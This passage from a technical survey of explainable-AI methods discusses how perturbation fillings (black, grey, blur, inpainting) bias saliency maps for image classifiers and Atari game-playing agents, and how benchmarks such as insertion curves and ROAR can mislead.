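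Averaged over all classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the whole mask and the highest with the broken one, so the network relied least on the outline with this method. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the gap between the two accuracies was much smaller with black or grey filling than with layer masking. The filling colour added to the problem, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey.

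These errors can make a tester overestimate or underestimate how much a network uses an object's surroundings. If a tester masks the sunglasses and the network still answers "sunglasses", the tester may conclude that it relies on the surrounding face when it is using the silhouette. In other classes, the fill colour pushes the network towards a wrong answer, so the tester underestimates how well it can use the surroundings. With black filling, ResNet-50 often mistook a masked prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a masked bee-eater for a kite or a vulture.

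The same problem arises when an engineer blacks out a pedestrian in a driving frame by tracing the outline. If the car still brakes, it may be braking for the person-shaped silhouette. A rectangular mask avoids this but covers more of the road.

### From plain colours to generated content

A filling should hide the original content without standing out, but simple fillings tend to do only one of these. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colour schemes for hiding image segments and reported that painting each segment in its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all of them. The difference grew with the number of segments, because a small segment is nearly uniform and its average colour is close to the original. *IBO* (2024), which proposes inpainting for microscope images of tissue, rejects blur for a similar reason.

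Generative models are meant to do both. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses them in an attribution method. The method searches for the smallest region that keeps the original label's score high when a generative model repaints everything else. It can also search for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score, but this version produced more artefacts. Chang and colleagues suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because there are 999 other classes and many changes to the image will push the network towards one of them.

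They compared six fillings on a ResNet classifier. Three were simple: the average colour, blur and noise. The other three used the visible surroundings: a local average, an image-completion network, and a stronger inpainting network, Contextual Attention GAN. On 1,971 photographs, the maps made with Contextual Attention GAN had the smallest share of their area outside the box around the labelled object. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can depend on things outside the box, as with the car and the road.

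Chang and colleagues also replaced pixels in order of importance on 1,533 photographs and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given amount. Maps made with the strongest inpainter required the fewest replacements. They concede that the comparison may favour this filling, because the same inpainter replaced the pixels. But maps made with the other two context-based fillings, which lacked this advantage, also beat those made with blur and noise. Agarwal and Nguyen apply the same idea without a new search procedure by replacing the grey filling in existing methods with generated content.

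Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, tested whether inpainted images are less unusual than masked ones. They used PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the parts of each object, such as an animal's head or legs. They masked parts in one set of images and inpainted the same parts in another, then compared each set with the originals using a distance based on optimal transport, which is roughly the least total change needed to turn one collection into the other. The inpainted set was closer to the originals.

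This supports the main claim for inpainting, but only for the collection as a whole. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that a picture can look plausible to a person yet be unlike anything in the training data.

The choice of inpainter also determines what the test removes. Badisa and Channappayya looked at six inpainting models and found that two of them, LaMa and ZITS, tended to paint the missing part back in. They chose a third, MI-GAN, partly because it filled the hole with background. An inpainter that is better by the usual standards can therefore be worse for removing things, as with the brake lights that an inpainter restores from context.

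Generated fillings can also introduce evidence for another class. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that natural content always belongs to some class. If a large hole in a photograph of a dog is filled with a duck, the classifier will correctly move towards "duck", and its drop in confidence for "dog" will depend partly on the duck. They suggest averaging over several fillings, which increases computation in proportion to the number of fillings.

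### How the filling reorders attribution methods

Researchers often use a test called pixel flipping to compare attribution methods. They rank an image's regions by a method's scores, remove them in order from either end of the ranking and track the model's output. If the method has found the regions that matter, the output should fall quickly when they start with the highest-scoring regions and slowly when they start with the lowest-scoring ones.

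The test depends on a filling, so it has the problems described above. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the test's assumption about distributions one of its most fatal flaws, since an output can fall because information is gone or because the image has become strange. Blücher and colleagues give an example in which the ranking of three common methods changes. The methods are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the plain gradient, which Blücher and colleagues call saliency, and all three use the network's internals.

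| Filling | Regions removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of random training images | Most important | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |
| Pieces of random training images | Least important | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Inpainting with a diffusion model | Most important | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Inpainting with a diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

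Integrated gradients ranks first in two of the set-ups and last in the other two, so a researcher who reported only one set-up could make it look like the best method or the worst. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, likewise note that different evaluation strategies produce conflicting rankings.

To find out which choices matter most, Blücher and colleagues replaced random sets of regions and recorded the probability that the model still gave to its original label, averaged over all amounts of removal. They varied one choice at a time and measured the spread of the middle half of the results. Varying the filling produced a spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

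They treat a high average as a sign that the model's outputs on the altered images are reliable, but the average also rises if the filling hides too little. For example, an inpainter that painted every object back would get an excellent score.

To address the conflicting rankings, they remove regions in both orders and use the gap between the two output curves. A harsh filling lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. Rankings based on the gap were consistent across 40 combinations of filling and other choices. Consistency is useful for a benchmark, but a method could rank first in all 40 and still be wrong about the model.

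Badisa and Channappayya also report that inpainting changed their ranking of explanation methods. They tested these on four vision transformers, and the method Beyond Intuition lost part of the lead it had held in tests with masked pixels. When they removed the most important parts first, one of its two versions still did best on their basic transformer, with an average accuracy of 22.29% (lower is better), while the others ranged from 22.74% to 24.03%. On a transformer trained with the DINO method, Generic Attribution did better, with 19.92% against 20.54% for Beyond Intuition. These differences are too small to be a sound basis for choosing a method.

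### Retraining and down-weighting

If the problem is that the model was not trained on masked images, one can train a model on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, the tester removes the pixels that the method ranks highest in every image in the data set, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get from the remaining ones.

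Retraining makes the masked images familiar to the network, but Badisa and Channappayya note that the network under evaluation is then no longer the one the explanation was about. For the earlier driving model that responds only to brake lights, a correct map marks those lights. The tester removes them from every image and trains a new model, which learns to use the red traffic light that accompanies them and brakes just as well. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the correct map gets a bad score. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the label that other pixels don't supply, and these may not be the pixels the original network uses.

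A retrained network can also learn from the masks. If an attribution method marks sunglasses along their outline, every training image of sunglasses has a hole of that shape, and the hole may be enough to predict the label. Accuracy would then stay high even though the removed pixels were important.

Training also takes a long time. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50. Comparing seven attribution methods at five levels of removal takes 35 such runs, or about 700 hours.

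Jain and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation, retraining each network once with a random half of the squares missing from every image. Because the squares are chosen at random, the outline of the missing area doesn't reveal the label. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less under masking, and its own LIME explanations now did better than random ones and those from other networks. Retraining made little difference for the transformer with dropped tokens. The retrained network is still a substitute for the original, and it may use more of the image because it was trained with half of each image missing. This objection doesn't apply if the developer trains the network this way from the start and uses that same network in practice.

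Qiu and colleagues leave the network alone and give less weight to strange images. They compute an inlier score for every altered image $I'$ from $h$, the similarity between the network's internal features for the image and those of the closest class:

$$s(I') = \frac{h(I') - h(\text{grey})}{h(I) - h(\text{grey})}$$

Qiu and colleagues give the original image $I$ a score of 1 and a completely grey image a score of 0, and cut off values outside this range. They multiply the model's output for each altered image by that image's score before combining the outputs into a map. The product is meant to approximate the probability that the image both belongs to the class and comes from the same distribution as the training data. They apply the correction to occlusion, RISE and LIME and report significant improvements on computational measures and in tests with people.

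How well this weighting works should depend on how the method combines the outputs. RISE averages them, so if all masked images are about equally strange, the weights only rescale the map. Methods that subtract outputs are more sensitive to the weights. In the driving example, the black patch over the pedestrian lowered the braking score from 0.90 to 0.85. With an inlier score of 0.5, the weighted output is 0.425 and the drop becomes 0.475. But a patch with the same inlier score on empty tarmac, which leaves the unweighted output at 0.90, would produce a drop of 0.45, so most of the pedestrian's apparent importance would come from the strangeness of the patch.

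The inlier score also mixes how ordinary an image is with how similar it is to a class. Removing the main object from a picture makes it less similar to any class, so its score will be low even if what remains is an ordinary picture of an empty field. The correction then adds to the effect it is supposed to clean up.

### Tests with known answers

None of these comparisons has a correct attribution map to check against, so some researchers build data sets that supply one. Jain and colleagues mention work that modifies a data set so that a model can only perform well by using features the researchers chose. For example, one could shuffle the labels of a set of photographs and then add a small mark to each that matches its new label. The rest of the photograph no longer predicts the label, so a network that does better than chance on new images must be using the mark, and a sound attribution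 method should highlight it.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a data set of synthetic birds whose parts can be removed individually. Removing the beak, for example, gives a properly drawn bird without a beak. The training set also contains birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such images. The drop in output after a part is removed is therefore a fair measure of how much the network depends on that part, and researchers can check whether an attribution method ranks the parts in the same way. However, the networks must be trained on cartoon-like birds, and a method that succeeds on them may fail on photographs.

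Badisa and Channappayya designed their inpainted photographs as a counterpart for ordinary networks. They removed one part at a time and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the drops in output and the importance a method had assigned to each part, then converted it to a score of $(1 + \rho)/2$. Chance agreement gives 50%. The best method scored 71.24% on the basic transformer, only a moderate correlation of about 0.42, and 86.31% on the DINO one, a correlation of about 0.73. The drops depend on the inpainter, so this reference is less reliable than the one from the synthetic birds.

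### Newer networks and a 2026 measurement

How a network reacts to a patch depends heavily on how it was trained, and training has changed since the first of these experiments. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. The standard model quickly lost confidence when they replaced regions of the image with the average colour. The other, trained with a newer procedure that alters the training images in many ways, confidently gave the correct label even when much of the image was covered. Badisa and Channappayya saw something similar in transformers. Inpainting regions instead of masking them improved the output of their basic model but made little difference to DINO or to a model trained with masked autoencoding, both of which learn from partial views of images.

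These training procedures often paste grey patches into the images, so a grey patch is familiar to the network, though not necessarily neutral. The finding about colour is therefore partly out of date for newer networks. The finding about shape held when Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the test with broken masks on a ResNet-50 trained this way. The network still used the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

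Missingness bias also occurs in transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, covering masked areas with black squares. In one scan the model correctly reported a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be.

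They propose a simple correction. The network stays as it is, and a linear formula adjusts its raw class scores $z$:

$$z' = Wz + b$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one as often as possible. With ten classes, this requires fitting only 110 numbers. The correction consistently reduced the bias and often beat retraining, although retraining did best on the brain scans. It also often beat a modified transformer that ignores masked squares, much as token dropping does, so leaving squares out may not always solve the problem. Replacing black with the average colour gave inconsistent results.

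Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, since such a simple adjustment removes much of it. But their measure compares how often the model predicts each label, and a linear adjustment of the class scores is well suited to restoring those frequencies. The fitting also rewards the corrected model for keeping its prediction when a mask hides the tumour, even though the prediction ought to change in that case. LIME explanations of the brain scans did improve on a separate measure of whether the top-ranked regions are enough to maintain the model's confidence.

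ViT-B/16 is an older design, and the medical images vary much less than the photographs in ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with the architecture and the variety of the data. A tester using patches on a game-playing agent or a driving model therefore has to measure the size of the effect on that agent and can't take it from these classifiers.

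## Benchmarks of pixel perturbations on Atari agents

An Atari screen is simpler than a photograph, usually with a few bright objects on a dark background. But an agent's output is harder to interpret than a class label, because its action scores can shift without changing the action it chooses. A saliency map made by perturbing pixels therefore depends on which outputs the tester compares and on what replaces each region.

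### The blur method

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) introduced a perturbation method designed for game-playing agents. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, a learning algorithm in which the network has an actor output that scores each possible action and a critic output that estimates future reward. The network receives one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at a time and has a memory that carries information from earlier frames.

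To score a location $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, they proceed as follows:

1. Blur a copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Blend the blurred copy into the original around $(i,j)$, with a weight that is greatest at the centre and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and leave its memory of earlier frames as it was.
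4. Compare the action scores with those for the original frame.

With $A(I_t)$ for the blurred copy and $M$ for the blending weight, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

Here $M$ is close to 1 where the picture changes, the reverse of the masks in the general recipe. The importance of the location is half the squared change in the actor's logits $\pi_u$, the raw action scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

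$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame altered. Applying the formula to the critic's estimate gives another map. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 runs per frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen.

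They preferred blur to a grey square because a square adds colour and edges. They describe blur as making the agent less certain where something is, but it also comes close to deleting small objects such as a ball. At the centre of the blur, a single bright pixel on a black background keeps only $1/(2\pi \cdot 3^2)$, or about 2%, of its brightness, while the middle of a wide wall of bricks hardly changes. The map may therefore understate how much the agent depends on the wall.

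### What the blur maps suggested about agents

Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to make several claims about strategy. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had assumed it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the maps showed high scores at the agent's paddle before the shot and almost none at the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting an opponent that always behaves the same way.

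The low score at the ball is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the current frame was blurred and the network could still have used its memory of the ball's path. Letting the agent play a less predictable opponent would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one. Follow-up tests were often missing at the time. Of the 46 map-based claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, only three came with additional experimental evidence.

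Maps of weak agents were also useful for investigating why they played poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's map did not mark the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards. They found that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it, which gave it little reason to learn to avoid them. The reward settings supported this explanation independently of the map.

Greydanus and colleagues also checked the method against a known answer. They added "hint pixels", which encoded the move an expert agent would make, to the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents saw random hint pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified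 a map, and that they had inserted the correct feature themselves. The test also favoured the method, because blur nearly erases small bright dots.

In a survey, 31 students watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The number who judged the control agent more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). With the maps, 67.7% said the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the hint pixels to choose its moves. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, but a second viewing alone is unlikely to have drawn so many students' attention to the hint pixels.

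### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored objects instead of locations. Their program finds objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of an object, such as a ghost, across the screen to find where it fits. It then paints each object over in the background colour and, as in the general recipe, subtracts the new q-value of the chosen action from the original one. Unlike the blur formula, which squares the change, the subtraction keeps the sign, so the map separates objects that raise the expected reward from those that lower it. The number of runs depends on the number of objects on the screen, not the number of pixels. However, the program can find only objects for which someone has supplied a template, so it would miss hint pixels or any other cue nobody had thought of.

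In an experiment with Ms. Pac-Man, forty people correctly matched maps to video clips 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they had to predict the agent's next move, those who saw maps after the clip were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. In one trial, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down. The screenshot group did better in another trial, so the maps' usefulness varied with the situation.

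### SARFA

Object masking relies on raw q-values, so it can mark a ghost as important merely because the whole situation is safer without it, much like the score display discussed earlier. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this problem. SARFA scores the effect of a change to the image, and it works with any method of filling in the masked pixels.

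It begins by turning the q-values into shares that add up to 1. With $q(I,a)$ for the q-value of action $a$ and $\hat a$ for the chosen action,

$$P(I,\hat a) = \frac{\exp q(I,\hat a)}{\sum_a \exp q(I,a)}, \qquad \Delta p = P(I,\hat a) - P(I',\hat a)$$

If every q-value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. They also want relevance, meaning that a region should score low if changing it mainly affects the other actions. To measure this, they leave out the chosen action, compute the shares of the remaining ones before and after the change, and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The two parts combine as

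$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The second expression is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an agent assigns q-values of 2, 1 and 0 to three actions and chooses the first. The table shows how each formula scores three possible effects of changing a region, with the blur formula applied to q-values.

| Effect of the change | Object masking | Blur formula | SARFA |
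|---|---|---|---|
| All three q-values fall by 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action's q-value falls by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Only the second action's q-value rises by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The blur formula gives its highest score to the top row, which doesn't affect the choice at all. In the bottom row, the second action ties with the chosen one, but object masking gives a score of 0 because it measures only the chosen action. SARFA is meant to downweight this row, but the penalty is slight because $K$ falls only from 1 to 0.94.

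Whether such a region should score low is also debatable. Puri and colleagues give a chess position in which removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and they regard the pawn as irrelevant to the move played. But if an agent prefers one move because an obstacle makes the alternative worse, the obstacle is part of the reason for its choice.

The main evidence for SARFA comes from chess, where the researchers removed one piece at a time. Forty players tried to solve puzzles with or without maps of the moves chosen by the chess program Stockfish. They solved 72.41% with SARFA maps, 56.67% without maps, 40.84% with maps from the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps from the formula of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The study also measures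 how well a map works as a hint, and a map could be a good hint without accurately showing how Stockfish chose its move. For Atari agents, Puri and colleagues offer only example frames, on which SARFA's maps look more focused.

They acknowledge that removing things can't show the importance of an empty space, such as an open file in chess. They also acknowledge the familiar problems of changing one feature at a time and of producing impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle.

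### A benchmark of five methods

Huber and colleagues compared occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA on the same agents. They trained four deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output a q-value for each action, on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each network's input was the last four frames in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. They made saliency maps for 1,000 states of each game. They call the blur method "Noise Sensitivity", although it blurs the image rather than adding noise.

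The first test was a parameter-randomisation check, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes a new saliency map after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps stayed similar on one of the three similarity measures, probably because that measure is sensitive to edges and LIME draws the same superpixel boundaries every time.

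The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. To find out why, Huber and colleagues altered one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. When they kept the blur but scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. The problem was therefore the scoring formula, which adds up changes over all actions, rather than the blur.

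A short calculation makes this plausible. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the signals that enter the output layer, and let $W$ be that layer's weights. The blur formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\Delta h\|^2$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, then on average

$$\|W\Delta h\|^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\|\Delta h\|^2$$

A region that strongly disturbs the earlier layers therefore tends to score high whatever the output layer has learned. The change in a single action's q-value can be positive or negative depending on the weights, so a map of that change is much less likely to look similar after the weights are randomised.

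Passing the check doesn't make a map correct. It only rules out methods whose maps barely depend on the network.

### Insertion curves

Huber and colleagues used insertion curves to measure fidelity, which is how closely a saliency map matches what changes the agent's output. They start with a canvas that is either all black or filled with random grey levels. They then restore the original image's pixels 84 at a time, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, and run the agent after each step. An image has 7,056 pixels, so this takes 84 steps. The insertion curve plots the agent's output against the number of restored pixels. If the highest-scored pixels are the ones that raise the output most, the curve rises early and the area under it is large.

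They measured two outputs. The value of the state was represented by the chosen action's q-value, divided by its q-value for the complete image. The choice of action was represented by the advantage, here the chosen action's q-value minus the average q-value over all actions. They also drew curves for random maps as a baseline.

The results for Frostbite depend heavily on the filling. Higher numbers are better.

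| Map | Output measured | Black canvas | Random canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | State value | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | State value | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random map | State value | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| SARFA with black circles | Advantage | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | Advantage | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Maps made with black patches score eleven times as high as random maps on the black canvas and lower than random maps on the other canvas. Maps made with grey patches show the opposite pattern. A researcher who had used only one canvas would have concluded that one filling works well and the other is useless. The journal article and the preprint by Huber and colleagues report the same insertion figures, but the preprint gives an incorrect formula for SARFA. It sets $K$ equal to the divergence $D$, which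 would reward the changes that the method is supposed to penalise. The journal article gives the correct formula.

The results vary widely from state to state, but this can't explain the large gaps. The smaller difference between 0.56 and 0.88 is less certain. The standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.1, which would give each average a standard error of about 0.03 if the 1,000 states were independent. The states come from a continuous stream of play, so the true uncertainty is greater. Each game also had only one trained agent.

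Occlusion showed the same reversal in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. In Breakout, black patches did better than grey ones on the black canvas and about as well on the random one. LIME did best on most measures in Breakout, where results also varied the most.

One reason for the reversal is that a black patch on a black background changes nothing, so a map made with black patches gives the background a score of zero. This is harmless on a black canvas, where the background is already in place, but a random canvas lacks the dark background, and restoring it may matter a great deal to the agent. Grey patches change a dark background, and they are closer to the random canvas, whose average is also mid-grey.

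This doesn't explain the results for blur, which also leaves a plain background unchanged. Researchers use blur partly to avoid depending on a fill colour, and Huber and colleagues were surprised that it did not help. With SARFA's formula held constant, blurred circles did well on the random canvas and poorly on the black one, much as grey patches had. The original blur method scored 0.58 and 0.83 for state value in Frostbite, close to random maps on both canvases. Its formula is a disadvantage here because squaring gives high scores both to pixels that raise the q-value and to pixels that lower it, so the test restores both kinds early.

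### The choice of output as a separate cause of disagreement

Two saliency maps can differ even when their methods use the same fill color. Occlusion and SARFA both used black in the main comparison, and which ranked higher on the black canvas depended on which output Huber and colleagues measured.

| Game and output | Occlusion | SARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, state value | 5.65 | 1.53 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 |
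| Ms. Pac-Man, state value | 3.08 | 0.83 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 |

The maps for Ms. Pac-Man show where the difference comes from. The other methods frequently marked the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. Both kinds of map can be right, because the score display can affect the agent's estimate of the situation without affecting which action it chooses.

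This kind of disagreement is easy to resolve by deciding in advance whether the question is about the situation or the choice. Choosing what to fill the perturbed region with is harder, because few people who look at a saliency map want to know specifically what would happen if part of the screen turned black. In Ms. Pac-Man, where covering an object with a black patch is much like deleting it, Huber and colleagues argue that SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice.

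### What a fidelity score can show

A fidelity score is partly circular if the test uses the same perturbation that made the map. Suppose that each pixel contributes a fixed amount to the output, so that restoring pixel $i$ on a black canvas $B$ adds $d_i$ regardless of which other pixels are visible. Blacking out pixel $i$ in the complete image then lowers the output by exactly $d_i$, and the occlusion map consists of these numbers. If the test restores $n$ pixels one by one and pixel $i$ comes in position $r_i$, the average output over the whole curve is

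$$f(B) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n - r_i + 1)\,d_i$$

This is largest when the pixels with the largest $d_i$ come first, which is the order the map gives. For such an agent, a map made with single-pixel black patches gets the best possible score on a black canvas by construction. On a canvas of another colour, each pixel's effect is different, so the best score is no longer guaranteed.

Real agents are not additive, so the score still carries some information. Occlusion changes one small patch and leaves everything else visible, whereas the early part of an insertion curve shows a few pixels with nearly everything else missing. A high score on a matching canvas means that the effects of single patches largely carry over to large combinations of patches. The score can reveal that a map misses redundant objects or strong interactions, but it can't show that black was a suitable way to represent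 absence, because any missingness bias affects both the map and the test.

Huber and colleagues decided against a deletion test, which removes pixels from the complete image, because they considered it too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. Their results show that the insertion test has much the same problem. They also tuned the methods on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states and choosing the best that took no more than three seconds per map. This probably inflates the scores somewhat, although the tuning averaged over both canvases and no tuned method did well on all four measurements.

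Each state-value curve ends at 1 because the researchers divide by the agent's output for the complete image. If the horizontal axis is the fraction of pixels restored, an average area of 5.65 means that the agent valued some incomplete frames at several times the complete one. A map can score this high by restoring everything that raises the q-value before anything that lowers it, which is in a sense the correct order. But the agent would never encounter these high-scoring frames in play, so its responses to them are weak evidence of what it does in the game.

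Deletion and insertion are still used for newer models. *Saliency-R1* (2026) scores saliency maps of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B by removing the most salient pixels or adding them to a blank canvas, and interprets good scores as a stronger causal effect of the highlighted regions. The scores measure the effect of swapping those regions for blank ones. They are scaled so that the blank image and the original are fixed reference points. Huber and colleagues tried and rejected a similar scaling because their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to the blank image than to the original, which inverted the curve. This should be less of a problem for a model scored on the likelihood of its own answer to the original image.

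Beating random maps on several canvases, including some unlike the fill used to make the map, is stronger evidence than a very high score on one canvas, but it still doesn't provide a correct answer to compare the map with. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as software in which they can trace every pixel back to the program and the joystick, and their version matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can test explanation methods on this fully known system, but it includes only the console, not the network that plays the games.

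Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the missing answer by comparing agents. They sum a map's scores over each object's pixels, average the sums over a fixed set of images, and track these averages through training for agents trained with four algorithms. Because the images stay the same, a change in an agent's averages must come from its weights. They repeat the main results with several kinds of map, including the blur method, and check them against behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well the agent still plays. Comparing agents removes some of a method's fixed biases, such as one towards small objects, but two agents may also react differently to the same perturbation. The behavioural test avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a map.

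## Editing game states and generating alternative frames

By editing the game itself, a researcher can see how an agent responds to an object without patching or blurring the screen. Atrey and colleagues used such edits to test conclusions people had drawn from saliency maps. Later researchers have used edits to test agents directly, or have trained networks to generate frames in which an agent would act differently.

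### Untested claims in the literature

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on four kinds of map. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps use the blur method, object maps are made by painting over whole objects, and attention maps come from networks with a built-in component that weights parts of the image.

Twenty-one of the claims were based on Jacobian maps, 11 on perturbation maps, nine on attention maps and five on object maps. Of the three claims with further experimental evidence, two relied on object maps and one on a perturbation map.

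The researchers tested three claims. They suspected that their agent for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, had not learned to surface when oxygen ran low, so they let it play several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two tests changed what was on the screen. When the researchers added a pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's usual route, the agent kept making the moves it had made in training. In Space Invaders, they inverted the enemy formation, but the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

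No experiment could settle some of the other claims. One is that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against it. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

Atrey and colleagues wrote three claims in this form and tested them with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the game's state, such as the position of a brick. Their agents played Breakout and Amidar and had trained for 40 million iterations with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm. They made Jacobian, perturbation and object maps of the edited states, and measured an object's saliency as the average of the map over a box around it.

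### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, knocking out a column of bricks opens a tunnel to the top of the wall. Hitting the ball through the tunnel is a famous strategy, and people often say that trained agents have discovered it. In one frame, the A2C agent's blur map scored the tunnel highly, which seems to support that claim.

If the agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall of bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The high saliency did not move with the tunnel in either case. When they slid the wall sideways a few pixels at a time, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that the saliency depended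 heavily on location.

Mirroring everything is the strongest of these tests because it preserves the distances between objects. Sliding only the wall changes the distance between the tunnel and the paddle, and even an agent that aims at tunnels might respond less to a distant one.

However, the reported results are saliency values, while the claim is about where the agent hits the ball. The agent may aim at tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them, or it may not aim at all. It could also aim at all tunnels while the blur method detects this on only one side. Counting how often the ball reached the tunnel in the original and mirrored games would help distinguish these possibilities.

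### Rewriting the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and tries to cover them all without meeting an enemy. The agent's saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same score at the same point each time. It could therefore choose its next move from the score.

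Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps
- fixing it for the whole game at a value from 0 to 200
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

The researchers averaged 50 runs of each version over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the researchers single out the resets and random numbers as harmful. However, the saliency of the score display followed a similar pattern over time to that in the unedited game.

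They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The coefficients ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four and 0.20 for the other, the fixed score, which had the correlation of 0.041.

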